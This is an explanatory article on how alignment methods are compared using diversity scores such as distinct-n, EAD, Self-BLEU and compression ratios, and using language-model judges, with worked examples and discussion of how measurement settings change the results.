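# Diversity scores and language-model judges in the evaluation of alignment methods

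## How alignment methods are compared with automatic scores

After pretraining, a language model goes through alignment training to make it follow instructions and give the kind of answer people prefer. There are several methods, new variants appear steadily, and anyone who proposes one has to show that it improves on the old ones. Reading thousands of answers by hand is slow and expensive, so the evidence often comes from two automatic measurements. A diversity score measures how much a model's outputs differ from one another, usually by counting the word sequences they share. A win rate is the share of head-to-head comparisons in which a second language model, acting as judge, prefers one system's answer.

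### What alignment training does to a model

A language model is a probability distribution over texts. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities. To generate an answer, a program repeatedly draws a token at random according to these probabilities and appends it to the text, so the same prompt can produce different answers.

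A setting called temperature controls how evenly the draws are spread across tokens. At temperature T, the program raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. For example, probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 for three candidate tokens become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at T = 0.5, and roughly 0.52, 0.33 and 0.16 at T = 1.5. Many set-ups also use top-p sampling, which excludes the least likely tokens. With p = 0.9, the program draws only from the most probable tokens whose probabilities together reach 90%.

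Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a pretrained model to predict the next token, as in pretraining, but on prompts paired with example answers. In an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a pretrained model continues the prompt "What is the capital of France?" with more questions about capitals. After SFT, the model answers the question.

SFT needs someone to supply good answers. Asking people which of two answers they prefer is often easier, and a reward model learns from these choices to give any answer a score r. Training fits the scores so that the probability of people preferring answer 1 to answer 2 is σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). This probability is 50% if the scores are equal and 73% if answer 1 scores 1 point higher.

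In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model only approximates what people want, so a language model trained too hard against it drifts towards bad answers that score well. To limit this, RLHF maximises the average reward minus a penalty, which is β times the KL divergence from the starting model. That divergence is the average of log(p(y)/p₀(y)) over answers y drawn from the new model p, where p₀ is the starting model, and it is zero when the two models agree. A large β keeps the new model close to the starting model.

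Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same objective but doesn't need a separate reward model. It takes pairs of a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂ and minimises −log σ(β·[log(p(y₁)/p₀(y₁)) − log(p(y₂)/p₀(y₂))]). This makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one than it was under the starting model. Current recipes run several of these stages in sequence and, as Lambert describes, add reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

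### Why the range of answers can narrow

The RLHF objective has an exact solution, in which the new model gives answer y to prompt x a probability proportional to p₀(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β). *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula and describes it as the base model exponentially tilted by the reward.

When β is small, training can turn a slight preference into a large difference in how often a model gives each response. Suppose the starting model tells two jokes equally often, and their rewards are 1.0 and 0.8. Under the reward model's formula, people prefer the first joke 55% of the time. The trained model tells that joke 55% of the time with β = 1, 88% with β = 0.1, and 98% with β = 0.05. In the last case, it tells the second joke only 2% of the time, even if the reward model is correct that 45% of people prefer it.

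This concentration on a few kinds of output where many would be acceptable is called mode collapse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward causes it and that the KL penalty only counteracts it. The preferences themselves can also contribute. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that annotators tend to prefer answers that are already likely under the base model, even when choosing between equally correct ones, so that a flawless reward model would still favour conventional answers.

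The evidence on SFT, which involves no reward, is more mixed. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed two lines of models through their training stages. SFT removed 62% of the base model's diversity in one and 38% in the other, where DPO then caused more of the loss than SFT did. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* measured diversity against that of the target data. It found that some models were too uniform and others too varied, and that fine-tuning could correct both problems. Loss of diversity is common enough that the survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists five recent methods meant to counter it.

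A win rate alone doesn't measure diversity, since the judge normally sees one answer per prompt from each system. A model that tells the same excellent joke every time is not penalized for repeating it. Incoherent text can also get a good diversity score, so that score isn't enough by itself either. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (Ahmed and Singh, 2026) compared ways of sampling stories from a model. Plain sampling at temperature 1.5 had the best diversity score but a win rate of 0%, because its stories nearly always turned into gibberish.

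### One evaluation from start to end

Suppose a team wants to compare plain SFT with SFT followed by DPO. It trains one model with each method, starting from the same base model, and picks perhaps 100 prompts that allow many good answers, such as story openings or requests for advice. Arithmetic questions would be useless because if the answers differed, some would be wrong. For each prompt, the team samples ten answers from each model at the same temperature, top-p and length limit, which gives 2,000 answers in all.

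To compute the diversity score, the team compares each model's ten answers to a prompt only with each other, then averages the results over all prompts. To compute the win rate, it puts one answer from each of the two models into a fixed template with the prompt and asks the judge which answer is better or whether they tie. Judges tend to favour an answer because of its position in the template, so the team either randomises the order or asks twice with the order reversed. The resulting table has one row per method and one column per measurement.

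A common shortcut for comparing more than two methods is to test each one against the same opponent. Ahmed and Singh did this for every sampling strategy, in random order, so each win rate applies only to that opponent.

### Reading a real table

In *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) ran an evaluation of this kind on six models of 8 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each on Alpaca, a set of about 52,000 instructions with answers, using the standard SFT loss (cross-entropy) and four alternatives designed to preserve variety or give rare examples more weight. One of these, TOFU, is their own. The test prompts were 100 four-sentence story openings and 129 short requests. Each model produced ten answers of up to 64 tokens per prompt, at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.9.

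Their diversity score is Self-BLEU, the average word-sequence overlap of each answer with the others, on a scale from 0 to 100 where higher means less varied. Their judge, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, graded every answer on its own from 0 to 5 for coherence, consistency and fluency, so the second column is a quality score and not a win rate. These are the results for one of the six, Mistral-12B:

| Training | Stories: Self-BLEU | Stories: quality | Requests: Self-BLEU | Requests: quality |
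|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 11.4 ± 4.7 | 3.9 ± 0.5 | 12.7 ± 7.0 | 3.8 ± 0.9 |
| Cross-entropy (standard SFT) | 22.5 ± 8.3 | 4.8 ± 0.2 | 44.5 ± 14.5 | 4.2 ± 0.7 |
| Focal loss | 16.8 ± 5.4 | 4.7 ± 0.2 | 29.3 ± 11.1 | 4.1 ± 0.7 |
| GEM | 14.3 ± 6.0 | 4.6 ± 0.3 | 27.7 ± 12.6 | 4.1 ± 0.7 |
| TOFU | 12.7 ± 4.7 | 4.6 ± 0.3 | 21.2 ± 8.8 | 4.0 ± 0.6 |
| λ-PR | 3.7 ± 0.7 | 2.5 ± 0.5 | 2.9 ± 0.8 | 2.0 ± 0.7 |

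In the row for standard SFT, Self-BLEU on stories is 22.5, against 11.4 for the base model, so the ten continuations of one opening overlap about twice as much as before. Quality rose from 3.9 to 4.8. The figure after ± is the standard deviation across prompts, which varies because some openings lead to more repetition than others. The uncertainty of the average is much smaller, about 0.8 (8.3 divided by the square root of 100 prompts). The standard deviation also doesn't measure how much the result would change if someone repeated the training.

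The λ-PR row has by far the lowest Self-BLEU and a quality score well below the base model's, which is a milder version of the gibberish problem. TOFU is harder to judge. Compared with standard SFT, it lowers Self-BLEU on stories from 22.5 to 12.7 but also lowers quality by 0.2 points, and the table provides no basis for weighing one change against the other.

Across six models and two prompt sets, standard SFT raised quality in all twelve cases and Self-BLEU in eleven. The paper also prints ten answers to a request for a funny joke. After standard SFT, Mistral-12B produced a joke about a chicken at a séance four times and one about untrustworthy atoms three times. The TOFU version's jokes were more varied, but one, that firefighters fight "because they have nine lives", makes little sense.

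### Where the two measurements came from

Self-BLEU predates alignment training in its present form. *Texygen* (Zhu, Lu and colleagues, 2018) proposed it for generative adversarial networks, in which a generator trains against a second network that tries to tell its output from real text. Such generators often ended up producing one sentence or a small set of near-copies, and the field had no good measure of diversity to detect this. BLEU already measured similarity between texts, so *Texygen* used it to compare a model's outputs with one another. The real training data in the paper were image captions, which are much shorter and plainer than a chatbot's answers.

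Language models came into use as judges in 2023, when Zheng, Chiang and colleagues replaced human raters with GPT-4 in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. Users strongly preferred chat models after alignment training, yet the models' scores on standard knowledge tests were hardly different from those of their base models. Human ratings did show the difference but were "exceptionally slow and costly". The paper describes both forms of judging that appear above. Grading answers singly takes fewer judgements when there are many systems, but it can miss small differences, and the grades may shift when the judge model changes. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) used preferences simulated by language models to train systems as well as to evaluate them.

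### Three separate questions

Three questions about an automatic score are easily confused: whether repeating the measurement would give the same result, whether the score measures what it is named for, and whether it supports a claim about the training method.

Repeatability is the easiest to check, but the check covers only the steps that are repeated. Ahmed and Singh averaged their win rates over ten runs, using the same prompts and generated texts each time. This averages out randomness in the judging, but not variation that would come from using new stories. Consistent verdicts can also be wrong. When Zheng and colleagues added three worked examples to GPT-4's instructions, the share of verdicts that stayed the same when the two answers were swapped rose from 65.0% to 77.5%, but they warned that "high consistency may not imply high accuracy".

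Self-BLEU is repeatable, but it measures shared wording, so gibberish can score as diverse. Klypa and Cherednichenko left code and ASCII art out of their prompts because the score is unreliable on such text. They measured quality with a language-model judge. When they raised the length limit from 64 to 256 tokens, the judge gave Mistral-12B's stories an average of 5.0 out of 5 under all four training losses they reran, so its scores could no longer show how much the extra diversity reduced quality.

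Even a repeatable and well-named score may depend on more than the training method. Standard SFT raised Self-BLEU in all but one of twelve cases, the exception being Qwen-3-8B on stories. The "before" model in that case had already been through alignment training and kept trying to reason step by step when it should have continued the story, so the comparison had no unaligned baseline. Numerical precision also affects scores. After standard SFT, Llama-3.1-8B scored 44.5 on the short requests when stored in a compressed 4-bit form and 52.7 at full precision, with the same quality grade. That gap is larger than some of the gaps between training losses. Win rates can be misleading when the judge also supplied the training preferences, as the design of *AlpacaFarm* allows, because a method can then win by fitting that judge's preferences, whether or not people share them.

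## Diversity scores built on n-gram overlap

Klypa and Cherednichenko reported Self-BLEU, which is one of a family of scores that count n-grams. An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words or tokens, so "cat" is a unigram (n = 1) and "the cat" is a bigram (n = 2). Outputs that share many n-grams count as similar regardless of what they mean. Embedding diversity is meant to capture meaning by comparing sentence vectors instead.

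Three short outputs are enough to work through the main scores by hand:

1. the cat sat on the mat
2. the cat sat on the rug
3. the cat lay on the mat

### Distinct-n

Distinct-n is the number of different n-grams in a set of outputs divided by the total number of n-grams. Higher values mean more varied wording. The three sentences contain 18 words, of which seven are different (the, cat, sat, on, mat, rug, lay), so distinct-1 is 7/18, or 0.389. Each sentence has five bigrams, and eight of the 15 are different, so distinct-2 is 8/15, or 0.533.

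Li, Galley and colleagues introduced the score in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (2016), where they were trying to fix chatbots that kept giving the same dull replies. On film dialogue, four stock phrases such as "I don't know" made up 32% of their baseline model's responses. They divided the number of different bigrams by the number of words, which differs slightly from the usual definition today and would give 8/18, or 0.444, for the example.

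The same paper has early evidence that a higher score doesn't mean better replies. On Twitter conversations, an older system based on machine translation had a distinct-2 of 0.351, against 0.270 for the new method. Crowd workers still preferred the new method's replies, although their instructions told them to favour specific replies over generic ones.

### Longer texts get lower scores

Li and colleagues divided the number of different words by the total amount of text so that the score would not favour long outputs. But this penalises long outputs instead. Every word adds to the total, while only new words add to the count of different words, so the score tends to fall as a text gets longer. Psychologists who used the same ratio to study children's speech had found this problem decades earlier.

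The effect appears even when nothing about the source of the words changes. Suppose a program draws words at random from a vocabulary of 10,000, each equally likely:

| Words drawn | Expected different words | Expected distinct-1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 0.995 |
| 1,000 | 952 | 0.952 |
| 10,000 | 6,321 | 0.632 |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 0.100 |

Alignment training often changes how long answers are, so a drop in distinct-n after training may only mean that the model now writes more.

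Expectation-adjusted distinct (EAD) is a correction from Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*. It divides the number of different words D by the number one would expect in a text of that length. Let V be the vocabulary size and C the number of words in the text. If every word is equally likely, a single draw misses a given word with probability (V − 1)/V, and all C draws miss it with probability ((V − 1)/V)^C. The word therefore appears at least once with probability 1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C. Adding this up over V words gives the expected count, so

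EAD = D / (V·[1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C]).

For the random draws in the table, EAD is about 1 at every length.

Real words are far from equally likely. The exact correction would need the probability that each word never occurs in the outputs, which Liu and colleagues could not calculate efficiently. They used the uniform case as an upper bound and assumed that the true expectation grows with length in roughly the same proportion. The assumption held for film subtitles and Reddit posts, where EAD stayed level as texts got longer, but not for Twitter, where EAD still fell. Liu and colleagues recommend checking how the score varies with text length on the training data before relying on it.

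EAD also corrects little for length when someone compares a handful of short answers with a handful of longer ones. With V = 30,522, the suggested value, ten outputs of 64 tokens have an expected count of 633, so EAD divides by 633 where distinct-1 divides by 640. At twice the length, EAD divides by 1,254 and distinct-1 by 1,280. In real text, common words start repeating within a sentence or two, so distinct-1 falls much faster with length than this correction assumes.

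Liu and colleagues also say that V hardly matters once it exceeds about 30,000. This is true for short texts but not for long ones. For 100,000 words, the expected count is about 29,400 with V = 30,522 and 63,200 with V = 100,000, so the choice of V changes the score by more than a factor of two. The choice of V also matters for bigrams. A vocabulary of 30,522 words allows about 930 million bigrams, and with V set to that number EAD is practically identical to distinct-2. If a program keeps V at 30,522 when it counts bigrams, a large collection can score above 1.

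The paper tested EAD against crowd workers' ratings of how diverse the responses from ten dialogue systems were. On one dataset, the Spearman correlation with these ratings rose from 0.42 for distinct-1 to 0.62 for EAD. On the other, it rose only from 0.62 to 0.65. Ten systems is a small sample for a correlation. The workers were also told that new words are harder to add in longer sentences and that they should judge each sentence's diversity relative to its length. Their ratings therefore already included the kind of adjustment that EAD makes, which makes the agreement less impressive.

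### BLEU and Self-BLEU

BLEU comes from machine translation, where it measures how much of a system's translation also appears in reference translations written by people. It has three parts.

The first is clipped precision. For each n, BLEU counts how many of the candidate's n-grams also occur in the references and divides by the candidate's total number of n-grams. An n-gram can count only as many times as it occurs in the single reference that contains it most often. Without this limit, the candidate "the the the the the the" would have a perfect unigram precision against the cat sentences. But no reference contains "the" more than twice, so only two of the six words count and the unigram precision p₁ is 2/6.

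The second part is the geometric mean of the precisions for n = 1 up to a maximum N, (p₁·p₂·…·p_N)^(1/N). The third is the brevity penalty, which stops very short candidates from scoring well just because they have few chances for error. If the candidate has c words and the reference closest to it in length has r words, the penalty is 1 when c is at least r and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise. The candidate "the cat" has perfect precision against the example sentences, but its penalty is e^(1 − 6/2), or 0.135.

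BLEU-N = penalty × (p₁·p₂·…·p_N)^(1/N)

Self-BLEU, as Zhu and colleagues defined it, takes each output in turn as the candidate, uses all the other outputs as references, and averages the results. Higher means less diverse, the opposite of distinct-n. With N = 2, the example gives:

| Candidate | Unigrams matched | Bigrams matched | BLEU-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the cat sat on the mat | 6/6 | 5/5 | 1.000 |
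| the cat sat on the rug | 5/6 | 4/5 | 0.816 |
| the cat lay on the mat | 5/6 | 3/5 | 0.707 |

All three sentences have six words, so the brevity penalty is 1, and Self-BLEU-2 is the average, 0.84. Many papers multiply the score by 100 and would report it as 84.

The first sentence scores 1 even though it isn't a copy of either of the others. It shares "cat sat" and "sat on" with the second sentence and "the mat" with the third, and BLEU counts matches from any of the references. A high Self-BLEU can therefore come from recombined phrases as well as from duplicates. The brevity penalty was useful in translation, where a very short answer is probably bad, but in Self-BLEU it lowers the score of a short output among long ones and so makes the set look more diverse.

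### Repetition inside one output and overlap between outputs

Distinct-n usually pools all the outputs before counting, so it doesn't distinguish repetition within an output from repetition across outputs. If one model produces "red blue green gold" twice, and another produces "red red blue blue" and then "green green gold gold", both sets contain four different words out of eight, so distinct-1 is 0.5 for both. The first model gave the same output twice, while the second repeated words within each output but used none of the same words in both. Self-BLEU-1 separates the two cases, with 1 for the first and 0 for the second.

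This matters when comparing a model before and after alignment training, because a model that gets stuck in loops can have a low pooled distinct-n even if its outputs are unlike one another. Training that stops the loops would then raise the score without making the outputs differ any more from one another. A simple check is to compute distinct-n within each output and report the average next to the pooled value. In the example, that average is 1.0 for the first model and 0.5 for the second.

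The choice of which outputs to compare matters just as much. Suppose there are N prompts and a model produces K outputs for each, with yᵢₖ standing for output k to prompt i. Let D be any diversity score that takes a set of texts. Then

per-input diversity = (1/N) · [D(y₁₁, …, y₁ₖ) + … + D(y_N1, …, y_NK)]

across-input diversity = D(y₁₁, y₂₁, …, y_N1)

where the first set runs over all K outputs to prompt 1. Per-input diversity measures how much the answers to one prompt vary, averaged over prompts. Across-input diversity takes a single answer to each prompt and measures how much those vary. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, used both. Other papers often say only "diversity". Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, define it over k outputs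 sampled independently for one prompt, which is the per-input kind. Li and colleagues pooled replies to different messages, which is the across-input kind.

A model can score very differently on per-input and across-input diversity. If it always answers "apple" when asked for a fruit and "Peru" when asked for a country, its answers to each question never vary, but the two answers share no words. In *Richness Is Not Evenness*, Srivastava (2026) measured the same gap in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct at temperature 0.1. Two draws of the next token agreed about 90% of the time on average when both came from the same context, but only about 2% of the time when they came from a mix of 200 contexts, so nearly all the variety came from the contexts rather than the model's choices.

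Across-input diversity depends heavily on the prompts. Responses to a hundred recipe requests will overlap more than responses to a hundred requests on unrelated subjects, so two across-input scores are comparable only if they come from the same prompts. The measure can detect a habit that persists across subjects, such as opening every answer with the same sentence.

### What changes a score when the model stays the same

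The table below applies different settings to the same three sentences. Every row is a reasonable reading of "distinct-2" or "Self-BLEU".

| Setting | Score |
|---|---|
| **Distinct-2** (higher = more diverse) | |
| Divide by number of bigrams | 0.533 |
| Divide by number of words | 0.444 |
| Join the sentences into one string first | 0.588 |
| Use only the first two sentences | 0.600 |
| **Self-BLEU** (higher = less diverse) | |
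| N = 2, other sentences together as references | 0.841 |
| N = 2, one reference at a time, averaged over pairs | 0.680 |
| N = 2, only the first two sentences | 0.816 |
| N = 3 | 0.765 |
| N = 4, no smoothing | 0.554 |
| N = 4, exponential smoothing | 0.681 |
| N = 4, add-one smoothing for n = 2 to 4 | 0.740 |

**Number of samples.** Adding the third sentence makes the set look less diverse on both scores, lowering distinct-2 from 0.600 to 0.533 and raising Self-BLEU-2 from 0.816 to 0.841. The drop in distinct-2 is the length problem again. Self-BLEU rises because each extra output is another reference that the other outputs can match. The first sentence scores 0.816 against the second alone and 1 against the second and third together. A score from 16 samples per prompt is therefore not comparable with one from ten. Averaging similarity over separate pairs avoids most of this problem, since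 an extra output doesn't systematically change how similar two random outputs are.

The original definition of Self-BLEU compares each output with all the others together as references. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (Shaib, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an average over all pairs of texts, which gives a lower number for the same sentences. Such differences are common. In *Understanding the Quality-Diversity Trade-off in Diffusion Language Models*, Buzzard (2025) found no standard implementation and saw "very significant differences" between the versions in different papers.

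Buzzard also reports that the original reference code includes each sentence among its own references, possibly by mistake. Each sentence would then match itself completely and have a BLEU of 1, so Self-BLEU would be 1 for any set of outputs. The scores in the *Texygen* paper go as low as 0.408, so the code that produced them can't have done this for every sentence. Anyone who reuses an old implementation can check it by running it on a few sentences with no words in common, for which the correct score without smoothing is 0.

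Self-BLEU falls as the maximum n-gram length, N, rises, because longer sequences are harder to match. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, SeqGAN's score fell from 0.950 at N = 2 to 0.489 at N = 5. The ranking of systems can also change with N. By this measure, LeakGAN was less diverse than TextGAN at N = 2 (0.966 against 0.942), more diverse at N = 3 (0.913 against 0.931), and less diverse again at N = 4 (0.848 against 0.804).

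**Smoothing.** The third cat sentence shares no four-word sequence with the others, so its p₄ is 0. The geometric mean is then also 0, even though shorter sequences match. Smoothing avoids this by replacing the zero with a small positive number. On the example, exponential smoothing, which Buzzard used, gives 0.681, and add-one smoothing for n = 2 to 4, which Srivastava used, gives 0.740. The choice of method affects short outputs most, because they contain few four-word sequences.

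N-gram overlap depends on the tokenizer. One that splits on spaces treats "mat" and "mat." as different words, and one that keeps capitals separates "The" from "the". Tokenizers that break words into pieces find more matches, since "walking" and "talking" may share an ending. The choice of tokenizer can even change whether diversity appears to rise or fall. For a Chinese model that Srivastava trained on its own output at temperature 1.1, one measure of variety fell when the unit was a character but rose by 3.61 bits when it was the model's own token, because the output had drifted from Chinese characters into a small Latin alphabet. Models from different families have different tokenizers, so a fair comparison requires converting all outputs back into text and applying one common tokenizer.

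Scores also depend on the software library used to compute them. Buzzard ran two standard BLEU programs on the same published outputs of another system and got 22.9 from one and 20.4 from the other. These were ordinary BLEU scores, which compare outputs with reference answers, but Self-BLEU uses the same programs.

**Temperature and other decoding settings.** A higher temperature tends to lower n-gram overlap, mostly by varying the phrasing. *Intent Factored Generation* (Ahmed, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) reports that raising the temperature often fails to add much variety of meaning before the text stops making sense. N-gram scores count the change in phrasing in full as diversity.

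One set of weights can produce a wide range of diversity scores. Buzzard trained a single model to paraphrase questions and changed only how it generated text, and Self-BLEU went from 44.2 to 88.6. Wang and colleagues therefore treat a model at one temperature as a single point on a plot of diversity against quality. They vary the temperature to trace a curve for each model, then compare the curves. If two curves coincide, the models differ only in where their default settings place them on the curve.

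Using the same temperature for every model is simpler but not neutral. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* sampled all its models at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, although the base model's recommended temperature is 1.0. The shared settings remove one difference between the models but make the base model's sampling less random than its developers intended.

The published configuration of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct includes a setting that is easy to miss, a repetition penalty of 1.1, which makes tokens less likely once they have appeared. Programs that load the model apply the penalty unless the user turns it off. Srivastava found that the penalty raised one measure of variety from 6.57 to 7.62 bits before any further training and reversed the direction of a later result.

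### When vocabulary shrinks and word use evens out

How a program splits text into segments can determine whether a model seems to have become more or less diverse. The clearest case is the main experiment in Srivastava's paper, in which GPT-2, a small language model, was repeatedly fine-tuned on its own output for nine generations. The sampling settings for measurement stayed the same throughout. The experiment was designed to study the effects of this self-training, not alignment training, but the measurement problem is the same.

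The study measured variety with Rényi entropies, a family of scores that give different weight to common and rare words. If pᵢ is the share of word i in a text, then

H_α = (1/(1 − α)) · log₂(p₁^α + p₂^α + …).

At α = 0, every word counts equally, and H₀ is the logarithm of richness, the number of different words in the text. As α approaches 1, the formula gives Shannon entropy. At α = 2, the sum in the formula is the probability that two words drawn at random from the text are the same. H₂ is called collision entropy, and it depends mostly on common words. As α goes to infinity, only the most common word matters.

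Richness (H₀) and collision entropy (H₂) can move in opposite directions. In a text with eight different words, where one makes up 65% of the text and the other seven 5% each, H₀ is 3 bits and H₂ is 1.18. If the writer switches to four words in equal shares, H₀ falls to 2 bits because the vocabulary has halved, and H₂ rises to 2 because no single word dominates any longer.

Something similar happened when GPT-2 was trained on its own text, generated at temperature 1 without top-p truncation. In samples of 13,000 words, the ninth generation used 24% fewer different words than the original model, but collision entropy rose by 0.91 bits, meaning that the chance of two randomly drawn words matching fell by almost half. Most of this fall came from function words such as "the", whose share dropped from 4.9% to 1.8% in longer samples. The model also became much worse at predicting human text. Its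 perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns lower probability to the actual next tokens, was 3.8 times the original model's.

The n-gram scores did not clearly show whether this model became more or less diverse. Distinct-1 fell by 0.065 and distinct-2 rose by 0.024. The study first computed Self-BLEU-4 on text split at line breaks, comparing each of up to 40 segments of at least eight tokens with ten others. The average change was −0.019, but its direction varied across the five repetitions of the experiment. When the same texts were split into fixed windows of 50 tokens instead, Self-BLEU fell in all five repetitions, which is usually read as an increase in diversity.

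The amount of text mattered too. In samples of up to 1,000 words, the ninth generation had more different words than the original in every repetition, and the loss of vocabulary appeared consistently only in samples of about 8,000 words or more. This is because rare words need a lot of text to show up, while using "the" less often raises the share of different words even in a short passage. The average share of different words in 100-word windows rose from 0.746 to 0.841, while the total vocabulary of the full samples fell by 43%. Fixed windows are a common way to make texts of different lengths comparable, but they measure local repetition and do not detect the loss of rare words.

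None of these changes is a reliable sign of damage. When Srivastava fine-tuned the model on human text, its vocabulary also shrank and its word use became more even, but it got better at predicting human text. The paper recommends reporting several entropies at a stated text length, along with a separate measure of quality. The results come from one small model trained on five literary works, so they can't establish how large such effects are in a modern chatbot. They do show that the same outputs can become more diverse by one measure and less diverse by another.

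### Compression ratios and redundant scores

A compression program such as gzip makes a file smaller by replacing repeated strings with references to where they appeared before. The more repetitive a collection of outputs is, the more it shrinks. Shaib and colleagues join all outputs into one text, compress it, and take

compression ratio = original size / compressed size.

A higher ratio means less diversity. Their text inverts the fraction in places, but all the ratios they report are above 2, which fits this formula. The calculation is fast and needs no choice of n. The ratio depends somewhat on the order of the outputs, because gzip only looks back about 32 kilobytes, or several thousand words, and misses repetitions that are further apart.

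Gzip can also be used to detect repeated grammar. A tagger first replaces each word with its part of speech, so "the cat sat" becomes "determiner, noun, verb". Gzip then compresses the sequence of tags, and sentences with the same structure count as similar even if their words differ.

The paper tested which scores carry separate information by applying nine of them to 500 news articles, human summaries of those articles, and summaries by six models. The compression ratio was strongly correlated with the scores based on counting different words or n-grams, so reporting it alongside distinct-n adds little. Self-BLEU and self-repetition, which counts how often four-word sequences from one output appear in others, were less redundant. The paper recommends reporting these two with both compression ratios. It advises against a similar score built on BERTScore, which compares texts through a neural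 network's representations, because that score hardly varied between sources.

The case for Self-BLEU as an independent measure is weaker than the low correlation suggests. On the main dataset, Self-BLEU was between 0 and 0.003 for seven of the nine text sources, and 0.036 and 0.047 for the other two, both models. A score that is almost zero for most sources can't correlate strongly with much. It was probably so low because each summary was about a different article, so it measured diversity across inputs, where there was little text to overlap. In Klypa and Cherednichenko's per-input tests, Self-BLEU was well above zero. The summaries can't show whether the compression ratio would be redundant with it there.

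Length also confounded these comparisons. The original news articles averaged 452 words and had a compression ratio of 2.62, while GPT-4's summaries averaged 55 words and had a ratio of 2.36. GPT-4's lower ratio made its summaries appear more diverse than the articles. The order reversed when Shaib and colleagues cut every text to the length of the shortest one for the same article, with the articles scoring 2.27 and GPT-4 scoring 2.29. But cutting discards repetition near the end of long texts and gives more weight to openings, which may be why Llama-2's ratio rose from 2.54 to 2.96. Researchers must also recalculate every score whenever someone adds a system with shorter outputs.

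A cleaner comparison used stories that people wrote alone or with a model's help. Each group's stories averaged between 370 and 375 words, so length can't explain the difference in the ratio, which was 2.90 for people writing alone, 2.94 with GPT-3, and 3.06 with a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions.

The other reason to prefer compression is that it takes less computing time. Self-BLEU compares every output with every other, so doubling the number of outputs roughly quadruples the work. For a collection of about 50,000 instructions, the paper estimated that Self-BLEU and similar pairwise scores would take 48 to 800 hours. For ten answers to a prompt, the computing time is negligible.

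### Settings that a paper has to state

A reader who wants to recompute a diversity score, or compare it with one from another paper, needs to know:

- the prompts, the number of outputs for each, and whether the score is per-input or across-input;
- the temperature, top-p, repetition penalty and length limit, with the average length of the outputs for every model;
- which text the score covers (for instance, with or without the model's reasoning), how the program cut it into segments, and which tokenizer it used;
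- for distinct-n and EAD, the values of n, the denominator, and V for each n;
- for Self-BLEU, the maximum n, the choice of references, the smoothing method, the software version, and whether the scale ends at 1 or 100;
- for a compression ratio, the program and which size is on top;
- how much the score varies when the team samples again and when it trains again.

Some papers already come close to a full description. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* reports averaging EAD over n = 1 to 5, using 16 outputs per prompt, and removing reasoning traces before scoring. Buzzard prints the settings string that the BLEU program generates. A full description fits in two or three lines: "Self-BLEU-4 on a 0–100 scale, ten outputs per prompt, each against the other nine together, averaged over 100 prompts; temperature 1.0, top-p 0.9, no repetition penalty, at most 64 tokens; sacrebleu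 2.4.0, lower case, 13a tokenizer, exponential smoothing."

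## Varied wording and varied meaning

N-gram scores measure how much the wording varies in a set of outputs, but a user who asks for ten ideas wants the ideas to differ. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, call these two properties form diversity and content diversity. In their example, one set of answers to the question "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?" includes "Pretty much everything" and "Why do you even care?", which differ in meaning. Another set includes "Not much" and "It was pretty dull", which express the same message in different words.

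A few short sentences are enough to separate the two properties (Self-BLEU is without smoothing):

| Outputs | Distinct-2 | Self-BLEU-2 |
|---|---|---|
| "the cat sat on the mat" / "a feline rested upon the carpet" / "our kitten lay across that rug" | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| "the cat sat on the mat" / "mat the on sat cat the" | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| "the drug is safe for children" / "the drug is not safe for children" | 0.64 | 0.76 |

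The three paraphrases get the best possible score on both measures, although they describe the same scene. A sentence paired with its reversal also gets the best possible score on both. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) lists shuffled word order among the changes that people don't regard as added diversity. The two sentences about the drug look the most alike, although they contradict each other.

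Mistaking rewording for new content is the more common of the two errors. Tevet and Berant observe that it is easy to reword a text without changing its content, but almost impossible to change the content without changing the words. The drug example works only because one word reverses the meaning. High overlap between long answers is therefore fairly good evidence that they repeat something, but low overlap is weak evidence that their ideas differ.

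### Testing the scores on sets of known diversity

Testing a diversity score requires sets of outputs whose diversity is already known. Tevet and Berant obtained such sets in two ways, for three tasks: ending a short story, replying to a Reddit comment, and continuing a three-word prompt.

For the temperature test, language models wrote ten responses per context at 100 temperatures between 0.2 and 1.2. A good diversity score should rise with temperature. For the content test, crowd workers wrote five responses to a context, making them as different as they could. They then picked one of their responses and rephrased it five times, keeping the content the same. For each task, this gave 100 sets with high content diversity and 100 with low, all with varied wording.

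Other crowd workers rated each set's diversity from 1 to 5, with ten ratings per set. In a pilot study, people had given badly written sets lower diversity ratings, so the instructions were to rate quality separately and then ignore it.

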